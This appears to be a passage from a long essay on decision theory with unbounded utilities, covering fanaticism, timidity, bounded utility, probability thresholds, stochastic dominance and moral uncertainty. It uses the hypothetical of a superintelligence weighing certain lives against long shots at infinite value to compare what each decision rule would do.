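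An agent that maximises expected value would give up 10^52 certain lives to play the game. Its chance of winning that many would be less than 1 in 10^51, because the coin would have to land tails 172 times in a row. Whatever it won, it would want to trade its winnings for another game, because the game's expected value is greater than any prize it offers.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, shows that the trouble goes deeper than this odd preference. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, proves that no way of ranking gambles can satisfy three conditions:

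- **Antisymmetry.** No gamble is both better and worse than another.
- **Unbounded utilities.** There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. More precisely, an even chance of the next outcome or a fixed baseline is better than getting the present outcome for certain.
- **Dominance.** If every part of a gamble is replaced by something better and the probabilities stay the same, the gamble as a whole becomes better.

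He doesn't assume that outcomes have numerical values, or that the ranking covers every pair of gambles. Numbers make the proof easier to follow, though. Let the baseline be no lives and let the prizes be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. The agent holds the gamble in the first two columns, and someone offers to replace each prize with the coin toss in the third:

| Original prize | Chance | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
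| No lives | 1/2 | An even chance of 0 or 1 |
| 1 life | 1/4 | An even chance of 0 or 3 |
| 3 lives | 1/8 | An even chance of 0 or 9 |
| 9 lives | 1/16 | An even chance of 0 or 27 |

The table continues in the same way forever, and every replacement is an improvement. For example, an even chance of 3 lives is worth 1.5 lives, which is more than 1. By dominance, the new gamble must be better than the old one.

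But the new gamble gives a 1/4 chance of 1 life, because half of the original 1/2 chance of nothing now leads to 1 life. It also gives a 1/8 chance of 3 lives, a 1/16 chance of 9 and so on, which leaves a 1/2 chance of nothing. These are the original chances, so the gamble is better than itself, which antisymmetry forbids.

### Adding unlimited bad outcomes

The contradiction follows from even weaker assumptions if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose the possible outcomes of a gamble are +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, and their probabilities start at 1/2 and halve each time. The agent can group the outcomes in pairs, starting with +1 and −3. That pair contributes 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and every later pair is also negative, so the gamble seems worse than nothing.

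The agent can also leave +1 on its own and start by pairing −3 with +9. That pair contributes −0.75 + 1.125, or +0.375, and every later pair is also positive, so the same gamble now seems better than nothing. To get this result, Christiano needs only a weaker form of dominance, under which a gamble is better than some outcome if every part of it is. He finds it hard to think of a more basic principle for choosing under uncertainty.

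He later wrote that he could at least imagine giving up dominance, so he tried replacing it. Under the new principle, someone who is indifferent between an outcome and every part of a gamble should also be indifferent between that outcome and the whole gamble. With a few other mild assumptions, this also leads to a contradiction.

An agent using the extended decision rule may avoid the paradox if only one outcome is infinitely good. In a footnote, Christiano describes an agent that always prefers the higher chance of that outcome and uses a finite one to break ties. This ranking is consistent because no prize is more than twice as good as the infinite one. But the paradox returns if there are larger and larger infinite prizes, such as ω, 3ω and 9ω. It also returns in the tie-breaking step if finite prizes can be arbitrarily good. Hyperreal numbers do not help, and Christiano thinks they make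 consistency even harder to achieve.

The easiest solution is to accept that value has an upper limit, although people who sincerely care without limit can't simply choose to stop. Another is to treat infinitely valuable gambles as incomparable. An agent that did this, given a 1 per cent chance of playing the St Petersburg gamble and a 99 per cent chance of a billion years of torture, might have no preference for swapping the two probabilities.

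Several commenters on the post proposed keeping unlimited value and restricting the gambles. One suggestion is to allow only gambles with finitely many outcomes, which may be all that physics permits. Another is to require that probabilities fall fast enough, as outcomes get better or worse, to keep expected values finite. Christiano doubts that the first suggestion keeps the spirit of unlimited value. If a child might one day face any of infinitely many decisions, parents who influence how the child will choose already face a gamble with infinitely many outcomes.

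The second suggestion conflicts with a common way of assigning credences. Many theorists think an ideal reasoner should give some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could describe, and more to those with shorter programs. One commenter sketches an argument that such a reasoner cannot avoid the St Petersburg gamble, because a short program can describe it.

### Christiano and Soares on the size of the universe

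Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, questioned whether the impossibility results affect real decisions, arguing that they assume an agent must be able to rank gambles built from infinitely many parts. Christiano agreed that someone could reasonably reject this assumption. But he said that a universe with 3^^^3 people seems to him only about 2^1000 times less likely than ours. That difference in probability is far too small to offset so large a population. He knew of nobody who seriously argued that we should be completely confident the universe isn't that large.

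Soares called this a good point but still had doubts. Christiano then explained that he runs into the same problem as soon as he thinks about how large the universe might be, and he gave four hypotheses with rough chances:

| Hypothesis | Rough chance | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A civilisation can last extraordinarily long by computing with almost no increase in entropy | At least 5% | Over 10^100 times as many happy lives |
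| Such a civilisation gets exponential returns from resources it gathers early | 1% | An even larger civilisation, so expanding quickly matters more |
| The universe is vastly larger than the part we can reach and contains many civilisations like ours | 20% | Avoiding extinction matters more than expanding quickly |
| Every possible set of physical constants exists | 5% | Another factor of 10^100 |

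The hypotheses can also be true together, and each combination increases the population by a far larger factor than it reduces the probability. An agent that places no limit on the value of a larger population can therefore always find a less likely hypothesis that matters more.

Christiano claims that such an agent can make any of these hypotheses dominate. It can pair every possible universe with a version in which civilisations last much longer and conclude that only the long-lived versions matter, or it can pair every universe with a much larger one and conclude that only size matters. This is the same rearrangement that made a gamble better than itself. He thinks that people who reason this way could just as easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

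The method would also distort what the agent expects to learn. Christiano says that if physicists found a theory with no unexplained constants, he might lower the fourth chance from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. An agent focused on the largest populations would have to act as if that discovery were less likely than the evidence suggests, only because fewer people would exist if it were made.

These hypotheses did not persuade Soares that expected value diverges. He set aside distant regions and universes with different physical constants because nobody here can affect them. He accepted that computing with very little energy could make a cosmically large difference, but expected that the need to correct errors would limit it. He thought that making the numbers truly enormous would require overturning modern physics.

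He also rejected the argument that any uncertainty about infinite utility forces an agent to take it seriously. He thinks "infinite utility" may turn out to be meaningless. He leaves it out of the model he uses to make decisions rather than assigning it a probability of zero, and he sees no need to add it merely because he might one day understand the subject differently. He said he would reconsider bounded utilities if expected values diverged even without the hypotheses he finds suspicious.

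Soares's reply works well for a person deciding what to do today, when most of the proposed infinities are out of reach or poorly understood. It is less useful to the superintelligence in this scenario, which is looking for ways to extend its reach and gives some credence to the physics that would allow it. The agent could use his defence only if it were allowed to leave a hypothesis out of its calculations before showing it was false.

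## Decision rules that would hold the agent back, and what they cost

Soares keeps infinite utility out of the model he uses to make decisions. The designers of a superintelligence could build in a similar rule, cap the value it assigns to any outcome, or have it ignore tiny chances. Any of these might stop it from giving up 10^52 good lives for a long shot at infinite value. But several philosophers argue that an agent that refuses long shots must make other choices that look at least as bad.

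### The devil's 50,000 trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. The person accepts, and the devil offers 100 years with probability 0.998. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

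A superintelligence that started with 10^52 good lives for certain could make about 46,000 such trades and end up with a 10^-20 chance of 10^46,052 lives.

Anyone who thinks the last ticket is worse than the first has to object somewhere. Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking gambles must do at least one of three things:

- **Accept fanaticism**, which they call recklessness, and agree that the last ticket is better.
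- **Accept timidity**, and refuse some trade along the way. For a timid agent, there is some prize so good that no finite increase in its size could make up for a slight drop in its probability.
- **Give up transitivity**, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The agent could then approve of every trade and still reject the result.

They say little about the third option, which they are not inclined to accept, and concentrate on the costs of the other two.

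A fanatical agent that accepts these trades for finite prizes must also accept them for infinite ones. If some finite prize at a probability of 10^-20 is better than 10^52 lives for certain, an infinite prize at the same probability must be better too. With one more plausible assumption, the agent must also prefer any increase in the chance of infinite good to any finite good, which is roughly the first step of the extended decision rule. The agent can reach this position without calculating an expected value.

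Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the danger with a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology. It is very confident that infinite value is impossible, and it is right. It can spend its resources on a utopia or on research into infinite value. If its members were fanatical, they would probably spend nearly everything on the research. They would grow more certain that it was hopeless, but would continue unless they became completely certain.

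### The trouble with refusing a trade

A timid agent might argue that even a slight drop in the chance of an enormous prize is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a case where the prize is unlikely from the start. Suppose a raffle has a one-in-ten chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. Engineers offer a new machine that saves 10,000, but 1 per cent of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. The next model saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions.

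Each model almost always saves ten times as many people as the one before, and at worst saves one fewer person. The thousandth model saves 10^1,003 people when it works and nobody when it malfunctions, so the chance of saving anyone falls from 0.1 to 0.099. An agent that is timid about this drop must deny that the thousandth model is better than the original machine, even though every upgrade was clearly an improvement.

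Wilkinson also poses a dilemma for those who reject fanaticism. If fanaticism is false, some long shot, however large its prize, is no better than a certain good of some size. If the long shot becomes better once the certain good is small enough, then multiplying all the values by the same number can change the agent's ranking. Wilkinson finds this absurd for an agent that values every additional life equally.

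Or perhaps the long shot never becomes better, however small the certain good. Then there must be two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial gain at the higher one. An agent that couldn't measure its credences with perfect precision would not know which side of the line between them it was on.

### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

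Timidity can also make an agent's choices depend on places it cannot affect. Beckstead and Thomas compare two projects for creating good lives. The larger project would create a trillion times as many lives as the smaller one and is a trillion times as likely to succeed, so it is obviously better. But suppose a distant galaxy, which neither project affects, contains good lives in exactly the circumstances where the larger project would succeed. The smaller project then slightly raises the chance that the world contains any good lives, and a timid agent may prefer it however many more lives the larger project would create.

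Wilkinson develops this into a version of the Egyptology objection, an old argument against judging worlds by their average well-being. If the average is what matters, whether it is good to have a child depends on how happy everyone else has been, so prospective parents ought to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were. A ceiling on value or utility brings back this problem, which adding up value was supposed to avoid, because past happiness can bring the world close to the ceiling and make new lives count for less.

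Even a rule that ignores known facts about Egypt can have problems when the facts are uncertain. The argument uses stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each possible level of value, and more likely to reach some. Almost everyone accepts that a dominating option is better. Taken alone, a long shot does not dominate a safe plan, because the safe plan is far more likely to produce some good.

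Uncertainty about the rest of the world can change this. Suppose the agent's uncertainty about how much good or bad happened elsewhere covers an enormous range in both directions. For any target for the total value of the world, a safe plan to create 10^52 good lives makes the difference only if everything else falls short by no more than 10^52 lives, which is a narrow band. A long shot that succeeds makes the difference however far short everything else falls. If the range is wide enough and extreme values are not too unlikely, the long shot is more likely to make the difference at every target, so it dominates the safe plan.

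An agent that rejects the long shot in isolation must therefore accept it when sufficiently unsure about Egypt. In the Indology objection, Wilkinson moves the uncertainty to the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists have more left to learn. The agent knows that if it did years of research and learned exactly how much value that civilisation contained, it would judge the long shot no better than the safe plan, whatever the answer. Until then, it has to judge the long shot better. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

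### Russell's reply

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, accepts neither the galaxy argument nor the Indology argument. The general principles that make them attractive conflict with fanaticism.

The galaxy argument relies on separability, the idea that distant events should not affect a choice if they are the same whichever option one takes. Russell tests this idea with the St Petersburg gamble, W, whose prizes are 2, 4, 8 good lives and so on. Two other gambles, X and Y, have the same chances, but their prizes are each one life smaller (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is clearly better than either.

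An extra coin flip can link the gambles. If the coin lands heads, X yields 1 life and Y yields one less than twice W's prize. If it lands tails, they swap. Each gamble keeps its original probabilities, but together they always yield twice what W does. If W yields 8 lives, for example, X and Y yield 1 and 15, for a total of 16.

Suppose X takes place here and Y in a distant galaxy. By separability, replacing X with W is an improvement, and so is replacing Y with a second copy of W that yields the same outcome as the first. But the two copies of W together yield twice what W yields, just as X and Y together did, so nothing has improved. If stochastic dominance holds and only the number of good lives matters, separability must be false.

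The Indology argument relies on a different principle, called reflection. If an agent would judge one option no better than another whatever it learned, it should already judge that option no better. But fanatics violate reflection too. Russell points out that fanaticism implies there are gambles like St Petersburg, which are better than any prize they can yield. If two such gambles are played separately and one is made slightly better, the fanatic must rank that one higher, while knowing that any prize it yielded would be worse than playing the other. The premises of the Indology argument therefore cannot all be true.

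This doesn't refute fanaticism, because weaker versions of both principles still support it. For example, separability could be limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes, though Russell sees no obvious reason to believe this version once the general one has failed. He doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and thinks every consistent position is very strange. Designers of a superintelligence therefore have to compare particular rules and their drawbacks. A simple test is whether each rule would let the agent give up 10^52 certain lives for a 10^-20 chance of infinite good and nothing otherwise.

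### Bounded utility

A bounded utility function limits how much any outcome can count. A simple version gives n good lives a utility of n / (n + k), which rises towards 1 as n grows but never exceeds it. The constant k is the number of lives worth half the maximum.

If k is 10^52, the certain lives have a utility of 0.5. Infinite good has a utility of 1, so a 10^-20 chance of it is worth only 10^-20, and the agent builds habitats. But if k is 10^80, the certain lives are worth about 10^-28, and the agent gambles. A ceiling on utility restrains the agent only if the resources it can reach would take it far enough towards that ceiling, which in this example requires k to be below about 10^72.

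Ordinary caution would not hold the agent back. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk lets an agent weight unlikely prizes by less than their probabilities. If the agent squared every probability, a 10^-20 chance would count as 10^-40, but infinity multiplied by 10^-40 is still infinite. For the same reason, Beckstead and Thomas conclude that Buchak's theory avoids fanaticism only if utility is also bounded.

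The main drawback appears near the ceiling, where huge gains count for almost nothing. Suppose k is 10^52 and the agent already expects 10^54 good lives. It would refuse a chance to multiply this by a million at a 1 per cent risk of ending up with nothing, because 10^54 lives already give it just over 99 per cent of the maximum.

Beckstead and Thomas give a stranger example. Suppose 10^10 extra years of happy life bring a person very close to the ceiling. One coin toss offers those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second offers 10^80 years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. With a low enough ceiling, the person should choose the first toss to avoid the extra second of misery.

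A floor on how bad an outcome can be is even harder to accept. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional years of suffering ever become less bad. An agent with such a floor would sometimes accept far more suffering in return for a slightly lower chance of any suffering at all.

Distant events also matter, since they can bring the world close to the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas point out that it isn't plausible that greatly helping hundreds of millions of very poor people would be trivial just because remote galaxies had flourished long ago. If the world already contained infinite good and no infinite bad, it would be at the ceiling whatever the agent did, and infinitarian paralysis would return.

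Russell describes a possible repair that caps nearby and distant value separately and then adds them. Then what happens far away has no effect on choices here. But once distant value is close to its cap, no further improvement there could make up for a large loss nearby, even if it created far more good lives than the loss destroyed.

Bounded utility also encourages some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the past was good, the world's utility is already near its upper bound and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing, whereas helping even a few people makes a relatively large difference if the theory is true. The rule might therefore favour helping a few people if the theory is true over helping everyone if it is false. A superintelligence that had filled its galaxies with good lives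 might likewise devote its efforts to plans that would help only if its records were wrong, even if that was very unlikely.

Moral uncertainty, meaning some credence in each of several conflicting moral theories, may remove the ceiling on the agent's utility. Suppose the agent compares options using expected utility, both within each theory and overall, and never goes against a preference that all its theories share. Beckstead and Thomas use a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to show that its overall utility must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. If just one theory has no ceiling, the sum has none, so even a very small credence in classical utilitarianism would make the agent fanatical. The agent could avoid this by following only the theory it finds most likely, but it would then ignore its moral uncertainty when it acts.

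### Probability thresholds

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends a modern version, calls this Nicolausian discounting. With a threshold of 10^-15, the superintelligence would ignore a 10^-20 chance of infinite good and build habitats instead.

Monton argues that people live only once and make too few decisions for long shots to average out. Wilkinson answers that this matters less in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of very many people, and their gambles can average out. His answer is weaker for a superintelligence betting on the laws of physics because, as Sandberg and Manheim noted, nobody can repeat that bet.

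Intuition also seems to support a threshold, but Wilkinson gives evidence that people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith offers another defence. He argues that no real agent can calculate with perfect precision, so a rule that lets it ignore impossible outcomes must allow some margin of error. Wilkinson objects that the new rule would need its own margin. If the agent may ignore chances below 10^-15, then by the same reasoning it may ignore those below 2 × 10^-15, then 3 × 10^-15, and eventually everything.

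A probability threshold for individual outcomes gives different answers depending on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas consider an even chance of ten more years of happy life. Treated as one outcome, its probability is far above any sensible threshold. But those ten years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and an agent that applied the threshold to each separately would ignore them all. The same problem arises for the habitats, because any fully detailed history of 10^52 lives is extraordinarily unlikely.

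Tail discounting avoids this by ranking an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a fixed share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. The agent's choice then no longer depends on how it describes the outcomes. If each share is 10^-15, a 10^-20 chance of infinite good falls within the top share, so the agent builds habitats. The philosopher Petra Kosonen, among others, discusses this version without endorsing it.

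But the agent's behaviour still changes abruptly at the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance of 10^80 lives just below the threshold is no better than a very slightly higher chance of a single life just above it. If new evidence raised a project's chance of success from 0.9 × 10^-15 to 1.1 × 10^-15, a superintelligence with infinite aims would go from ignoring the project to being willing to make any finite sacrifice for it.

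Small risks can also add up. Suppose each experiment in universe creation has a 10^-16 chance of destroying the reachable resources. An agent that judged the experiments one at a time would ignore this risk every time. After 10^16 experiments, the chance that the resources had been destroyed would be about 63 per cent.

Tarsney identifies a further gap, since most real choices involve small differences between ordinary probabilities. One more vote, for example, might slightly raise a candidate's 50 per cent chance of winning. Similarly, a superintelligence might think its world has a 30 per cent chance of containing infinite good whatever it does, which is far too likely for tail discounting to ignore. An experiment that raised that chance by 10^-20 could then still outweigh 10^52 lives.

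He describes a stricter rule, quantile discounting, that closes this gap. The agent orders each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and compares the two options at each quantile. If one option is better at all quantiles except those covering a small enough total probability, the agent chooses it, no matter how much better the other option is at those quantiles.

But this rule can lead the agent in a circle. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely cases and the agent ignores any sliver of up to one in 1,000. It starts with 1,001 good lives in every case, and someone offers it a series of trades:

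| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| After trade 1 | 1 | 1,002 | 1,002 | 1,002 |
| After trade 2 | 2 | 2 | 1,003 | 1,003 |
| After trade 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each trade adds one life in 999 cases and removes 1,000 lives in the remaining one. The agent accepts them all and ends up with 1,000 lives for certain instead of 1,001. It prefers 1,001 to 1,000, so its preferences form a loop.

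Tarsney proves that the problem is general. Suppose every outcome can be at least slightly improved, and a better certain outcome is always preferable to a worse one. Then any rule that always prefers some sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability produces such loops. He allows that the loops may be very long. An agent that ignores differences below 10^-15 may have no loop shorter than 10^15 steps, which would be hard to exploit in a human lifetime. But a superintelligence managing galaxies for billions of years might well make that many choices.

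The agent could also adopt a prior that gives larger payoffs lower probabilities, but this helps only if the prior gives infinite payoffs a probability of zero.

### Infinity shades

Bostrom considers a more direct approach, which he calls "infinity shades". The agent ignores every possibility in which the world contains infinite value when it chooses what to do. In the test case it would build habitats, even if the chance of infinite good were 50 per cent.

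He objects with a case about a research council that can fund only one of two groups of physicists. A group in Oxford wants to study a theory on which the world is infinite, and a group in Cambridge wants to study a rival theory on which it is finite. Funding whichever theory turns out to be true would do more good, and on the ordinary evidence the Oxford application is slightly stronger. But a council member wearing infinity shades ignores every world in which the Oxford theory is true, and so funds Cambridge for a reason unrelated to the quality of the research.

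A superintelligence would face this problem whenever its plans depended on cosmology. If it were 99.9 per cent confident that the universe was infinite, it would base its choices entirely on the remaining 0.1 per cent, and if it became certain, it would have no possibilities left to consider.

Infinity shades also don't stop an agent from gambling on finite long shots. An agent that otherwise maximised expected value would still give up 10^52 certain lives for a 10^-20 chance of 10^80 lives. It would also need a ceiling or a threshold, and would then have that rule's drawbacks.

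### Stochastic dominance as the whole rule

In *Exceeding Expectations* (2020), Tarsney proposed that stochastic dominance is the only principle an agent must follow when choosing under risk. The agent must prefer an option that dominates another, but may choose either if neither dominates.

In the test case, taken on its own, the rule lets the agent choose either option, because the habitats give a far better chance of at least 10^52 lives while the gamble gives a better chance of infinite good. Russell calls this a half-hearted rejection of fanaticism, since the rule does not count the gamble as worse.

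The freedom disappears if the agent is sufficiently uncertain about the rest of the world. Wilkinson illustrates this with a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which extreme values are much more likely than on a normal distribution. The gamble is certain to dominate if the curve's scale, which measures its spread, is at least the size of the safe good divided by the probability of winning. For a safe good of 10^52 lives and a probability of 10^-20, that threshold is 10^72 lives. For a probability of 10^-100, it is 10^152 lives.

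Background uncertainty thus makes the rule require some of the same choices as expected value, at probabilities that depend on how large and varied the agent thinks the universe might be. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argued that the number of inhabited planets is uncertain enough to make many gambles compulsory at odds of one in a billion, and probably at much longer odds. Wilkinson adds that even a small credence in a distribution of the right kind can be enough. A superintelligence that followed this rule and took very large universes seriously might still have to gamble.

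These calculations assume that the rest of the world has a finite total value. Stochastic dominance compares the chances of reaching better outcomes, so it needs a ranking of outcomes. If the agent is certain that the world contains infinite good and infinite bad, the total is undefined, and the agent cannot tell whether adding 10^52 lives improves it. If the agent counts all such worlds as equally good, all its acts tie and the rule permits any of them. An agent that is unsure whether the world is infinite can still compare its acts in the finite cases, much as it does in the second step of the extended decision rule.

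The rule's other drawback is that it gives little guidance. Most ordinary choices also involve options that do not dominate one another, and without suitable background uncertainty, the agent may choose any of them. Russell notes that the rule doesn't satisfy separability either, so distant events can still affect which options it forbids.

### Moderation

Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should allow incomplete preferences, so that an agent may have no ranking of a safe plan and a long shot. Such an agent can avoid the loop by treating each choice as a commitment. Offered the 1,000 trades above, it might accept the first 999, just as an agent that ignores small chances would. It would refuse the last, because accepting all 1,000 would leave it with 1,000 certain lives when it could have kept 1,001.

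This shows that an agent can turn down many long shots without contradicting itself. But it gives the agent no reason to turn them down, and neither does Ord's suggestion that morality can demand only so much. A superintelligence with no preference between habitats and universe creation would be free to choose either, so its designers would have to add a separate rule favouring the safe plan.

The philosopher Jacob Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that some arguments for fanaticism count only against the less plausible moderate views, and that the others raise problems that fanatics face too. He therefore sees little reason to abandon the common-sense view that tiny chances of enormous value don't always outweigh a certain good.

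Russell's results support the second part of this argument, since fanatics cannot keep separability and reflection, and moderates cannot always keep them either. If both sides must give up something attractive, then fanaticism being so hard to believe is a good reason to reject it. But the moderate rules still have all their drawbacks. The designers would have to decide how small a chance the superintelligence may ignore, or how many lives bring it close to the ceiling. A person can leave such limits vague, and Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a vague threshold might seem less arbitrary, but the designers may have to choose a number. If they set the ceiling too high or the threshold too low, the agent will gamble anyway.

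## How much of the universe each kind of agent would spend

In most of the examples so far, the agent has either built habitats or put all its resources into an unlikely route to infinite value. But a superintelligence that controlled billions of galaxies could use some galaxies for each. A simple model can show how each decision rule would divide them. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the chance of success or how spending would change it.

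### A simple model

Suppose the agent spends a share r of its resources searching for a route to infinite value. The search succeeds with probability

p(r) = 10^-20 × (1 − e^(−r/0.1)).

The remaining resources support good lives and produce a finite value of 1 − r. A value of 1 is therefore the value of using all the resources to support good lives, for example 10^52 of them.

Each extra unit of spending raises the chance of success by less than the one before. Spending the first tenth of the resources brings the chance to 63 per cent of its upper limit of 10^-20, and spending the first half brings it to 99.3 per cent of that limit.

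| Decision rule | Share spent on the search |
|---|---|
| Extended decision rule | 100% |
| Expected value, prize worth 10^19 times the finite good | 0% |
| Expected value, prize worth 10^20 times the finite good | 23% |
| Expected value, prize worth 10^22 times the finite good | 69% |
| Expected value, prize worth at least 2.2 × 10^23 times the finite good | 100% |
| Probability threshold above 10^-20 | 0% |

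Under the extended decision rule, the agent spends all its resources searching for infinite good, because more spending always raises the chance of success. It spends even the last tenth, which could have supported 10^51 good lives, to raise that chance by only about 8 × 10^-25.

This result depends on the chance never levelling off completely. If spending beyond 30 per cent made no difference to the chance, the rule's second step would apply, and the agent would spend the other 70 per cent on habitats unless it could use that share on some other route.

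With a finite prize, an agent that maximises expected value may divide its resources. If the prize is worth N times the whole finite good, the expected value is (1 − r) + N × p(r). Moving slightly more resources to the search raises this value as long as N × 10^-19 × e^(−r/0.1) is greater than 1. The best share for the search is r = 0.1 × ln(N × 10^-19), or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range.

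With 10^52 lives at stake, the agent starts searching once the prize exceeds 10^71 lives, and it stops building habitats altogether at about 2.2 × 10^75. The second prize is 22,000 times the first, which is a small difference for estimates of this kind, so a new guess could easily take the agent from building only habitats to building none.

If the probability threshold is above 10^-20, the agent ignores the search no matter how much it could spend. But if the designers set the threshold at 5 × 10^-21, the chance of success passes it once the agent spends about 7 per cent of its resources, so the agent can no longer ignore the prize. If the prize is infinite, the agent then spends all its resources.

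### Why a ceiling may not protect the resources

An agent with bounded utility can still spend a large share of its resources on seeking infinite value. Suppose the utility of habitats is 1 − e^(−(1−r)/0.01), where 1 − r is the share of resources spent on them. One per cent of the resources then provides 63 per cent of the maximum utility habitats could give, and 5 per cent provides 99.3 per cent. Suppose also that the infinite prize adds only 1, no more than the best possible outcome without it.

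The agent still spends about 47 per cent of its resources on the search. Once it has built most of the habitats, more of them add so little utility that even a tiny chance of the prize is worth more. The agent gives up only about 10^-23 of its own utility for a chance of nearly 10^-20 of gaining 1, but someone who counts every life equally would count the loss as 4.7 × 10^51 good lives.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the utility of additional habitats declines. If 0.1 per cent of the resources provided 63 per cent of the maximum utility, the agent would spend 94 per cent on the search. If it took more than about 2.1 per cent to reach that level, the agent would spend nothing on the search. If utility instead followed the formula n / (n + k), it would approach its maximum much more slowly, and the agent would search only if k were below about 10^33 lives.

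In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill expect that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. Those preferences need not be altruistic, since someone might want to collect galaxies for their own sake. A superintelligence with several aims could behave similarly, satisfying its modest aims with a small share of resources and using the rest for the aim it can never satisfy.

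### Why failure doesn't end the search

An agent that searches for a route to infinite value and finds nothing should become less confident that one exists. One can read the model's 10^-20 as the agent's credence, before searching, that a route exists, and the rest of the formula as the chance of finding it if it does. After an unsuccessful search using half the resources, the credence falls to about 7 × 10^-23. After a search using 90 per cent, it is about 10^-24, and it keeps falling without ever reaching zero.

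Because of this decline, an agent seeking a finite prize eventually has reason to stop searching. If the prize is worth 10^20 times the finite good, the agent plans to spend 23 per cent of the universe. Once it has spent that much, its credence has fallen to 10^-21, and the expected gain from further searching is less than the value of the resources it would use. Failing to find the prize gives the agent no reason to change its plan, because the plan already allowed for failure.

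The extended decision rule has no such stopping point. An agent following it would keep searching as long as more searching improved the balance between the chances of infinite good and infinite bad, however slightly. If one route began to look hopeless, the agent could switch to another. It would build habitats only if doing so helped the search, or if no other use of the remaining resources would improve that balance.

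An agent that achieved infinite value would stop spending resources only if it were certain it had succeeded. An agent that measures value with hyperreal numbers might continue even then, because two infinite futures could be worth more than one.

### When one per cent of credence takes everything

Designers who are unsure which values are right might build a superintelligence with credence in several moral theories. It would need a way to combine them. A prominent proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reason a given theory provides for choosing it. For each option, the agent multiplies the choiceworthiness under each theory by its credence in that theory and adds the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total.

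MacAskill and Ord defend this rule in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018). They apply it to cases where every theory measures how much better one option is than another, and where the agent can compare these measurements across theories.

Suppose a superintelligence has 99 per cent credence in a theory that values only the habitats and 1 per cent in one that also values the prize without limit. Both theories assign the same value to the habitats. If the prize is infinite, the agent spends everything on the search, and would do so even if its credence in the second theory were one in a trillion. If the prize is finite, it must be 100 times larger to have the same effect as it would if the agent were certain of the second theory. The agent starts searching when the prize is worth 10^21 times the finite good, and spends everything on the search when the prize is worth at least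 about 2.2 × 10^25 times the finite good.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give an example with a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains one collapsed person, while the room on the left has an even chance of containing four people. The robot has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism and 1 per cent in a theory on which it has an absolute duty to save a person in immediate danger:

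| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Absolute duty (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it is almost certain it should go left. Szabo and colleagues define degrees of fanaticism by how little credence a theory can have and still dominate the decision. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical to the highest degree.

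They also prove that choosing the option with the highest median rating isn't fanatical at all. To find the median, the agent ranks the theories' ratings of an option, weights them by credence and takes the middle one. The robot would go left under this method. But with only two theories, the median comes from the one with more than half the credence, so a superintelligence using this method could spend nothing on the search at 49 per cent credence in unbounded value and everything at 51 per cent.

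### Attempts to repair the rule

In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) considers several ways to keep expected choiceworthiness without letting unlikely theories dominate. One is to convert every theory's figures into utilities with a ceiling. In Baker's example, an agent has 99.999 per cent credence in a moderate theory, on which act A scores 10 and act B scores 5. The agent has 0.001 per cent credence in a fanatical theory, on which A scores 5 and B scores 1,000,000. Without a ceiling, B has an expected choiceworthiness of about 15, against about 10 for A. With a ceiling of 100, A scores about 10 and B about 5.

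But a ceiling can also make the agent ignore large differences in stakes. Suppose the agent has 49 per cent credence in a theory on which 100,000 units are at stake and 51 per cent in one on which 10,000 are. Both figures are far above the ceiling, so they count equally, and the agent follows the lower-stakes theory because it has slightly more credence in it.

The agent should also be unsure whether to use a ceiling. If it gives some credence to the version of the rule without one, the decision is infinitely more important under that version, and the problem may return when the agent weighs the two versions against each other. Baker notes that there is no agreed theory for settling that kind of uncertainty.

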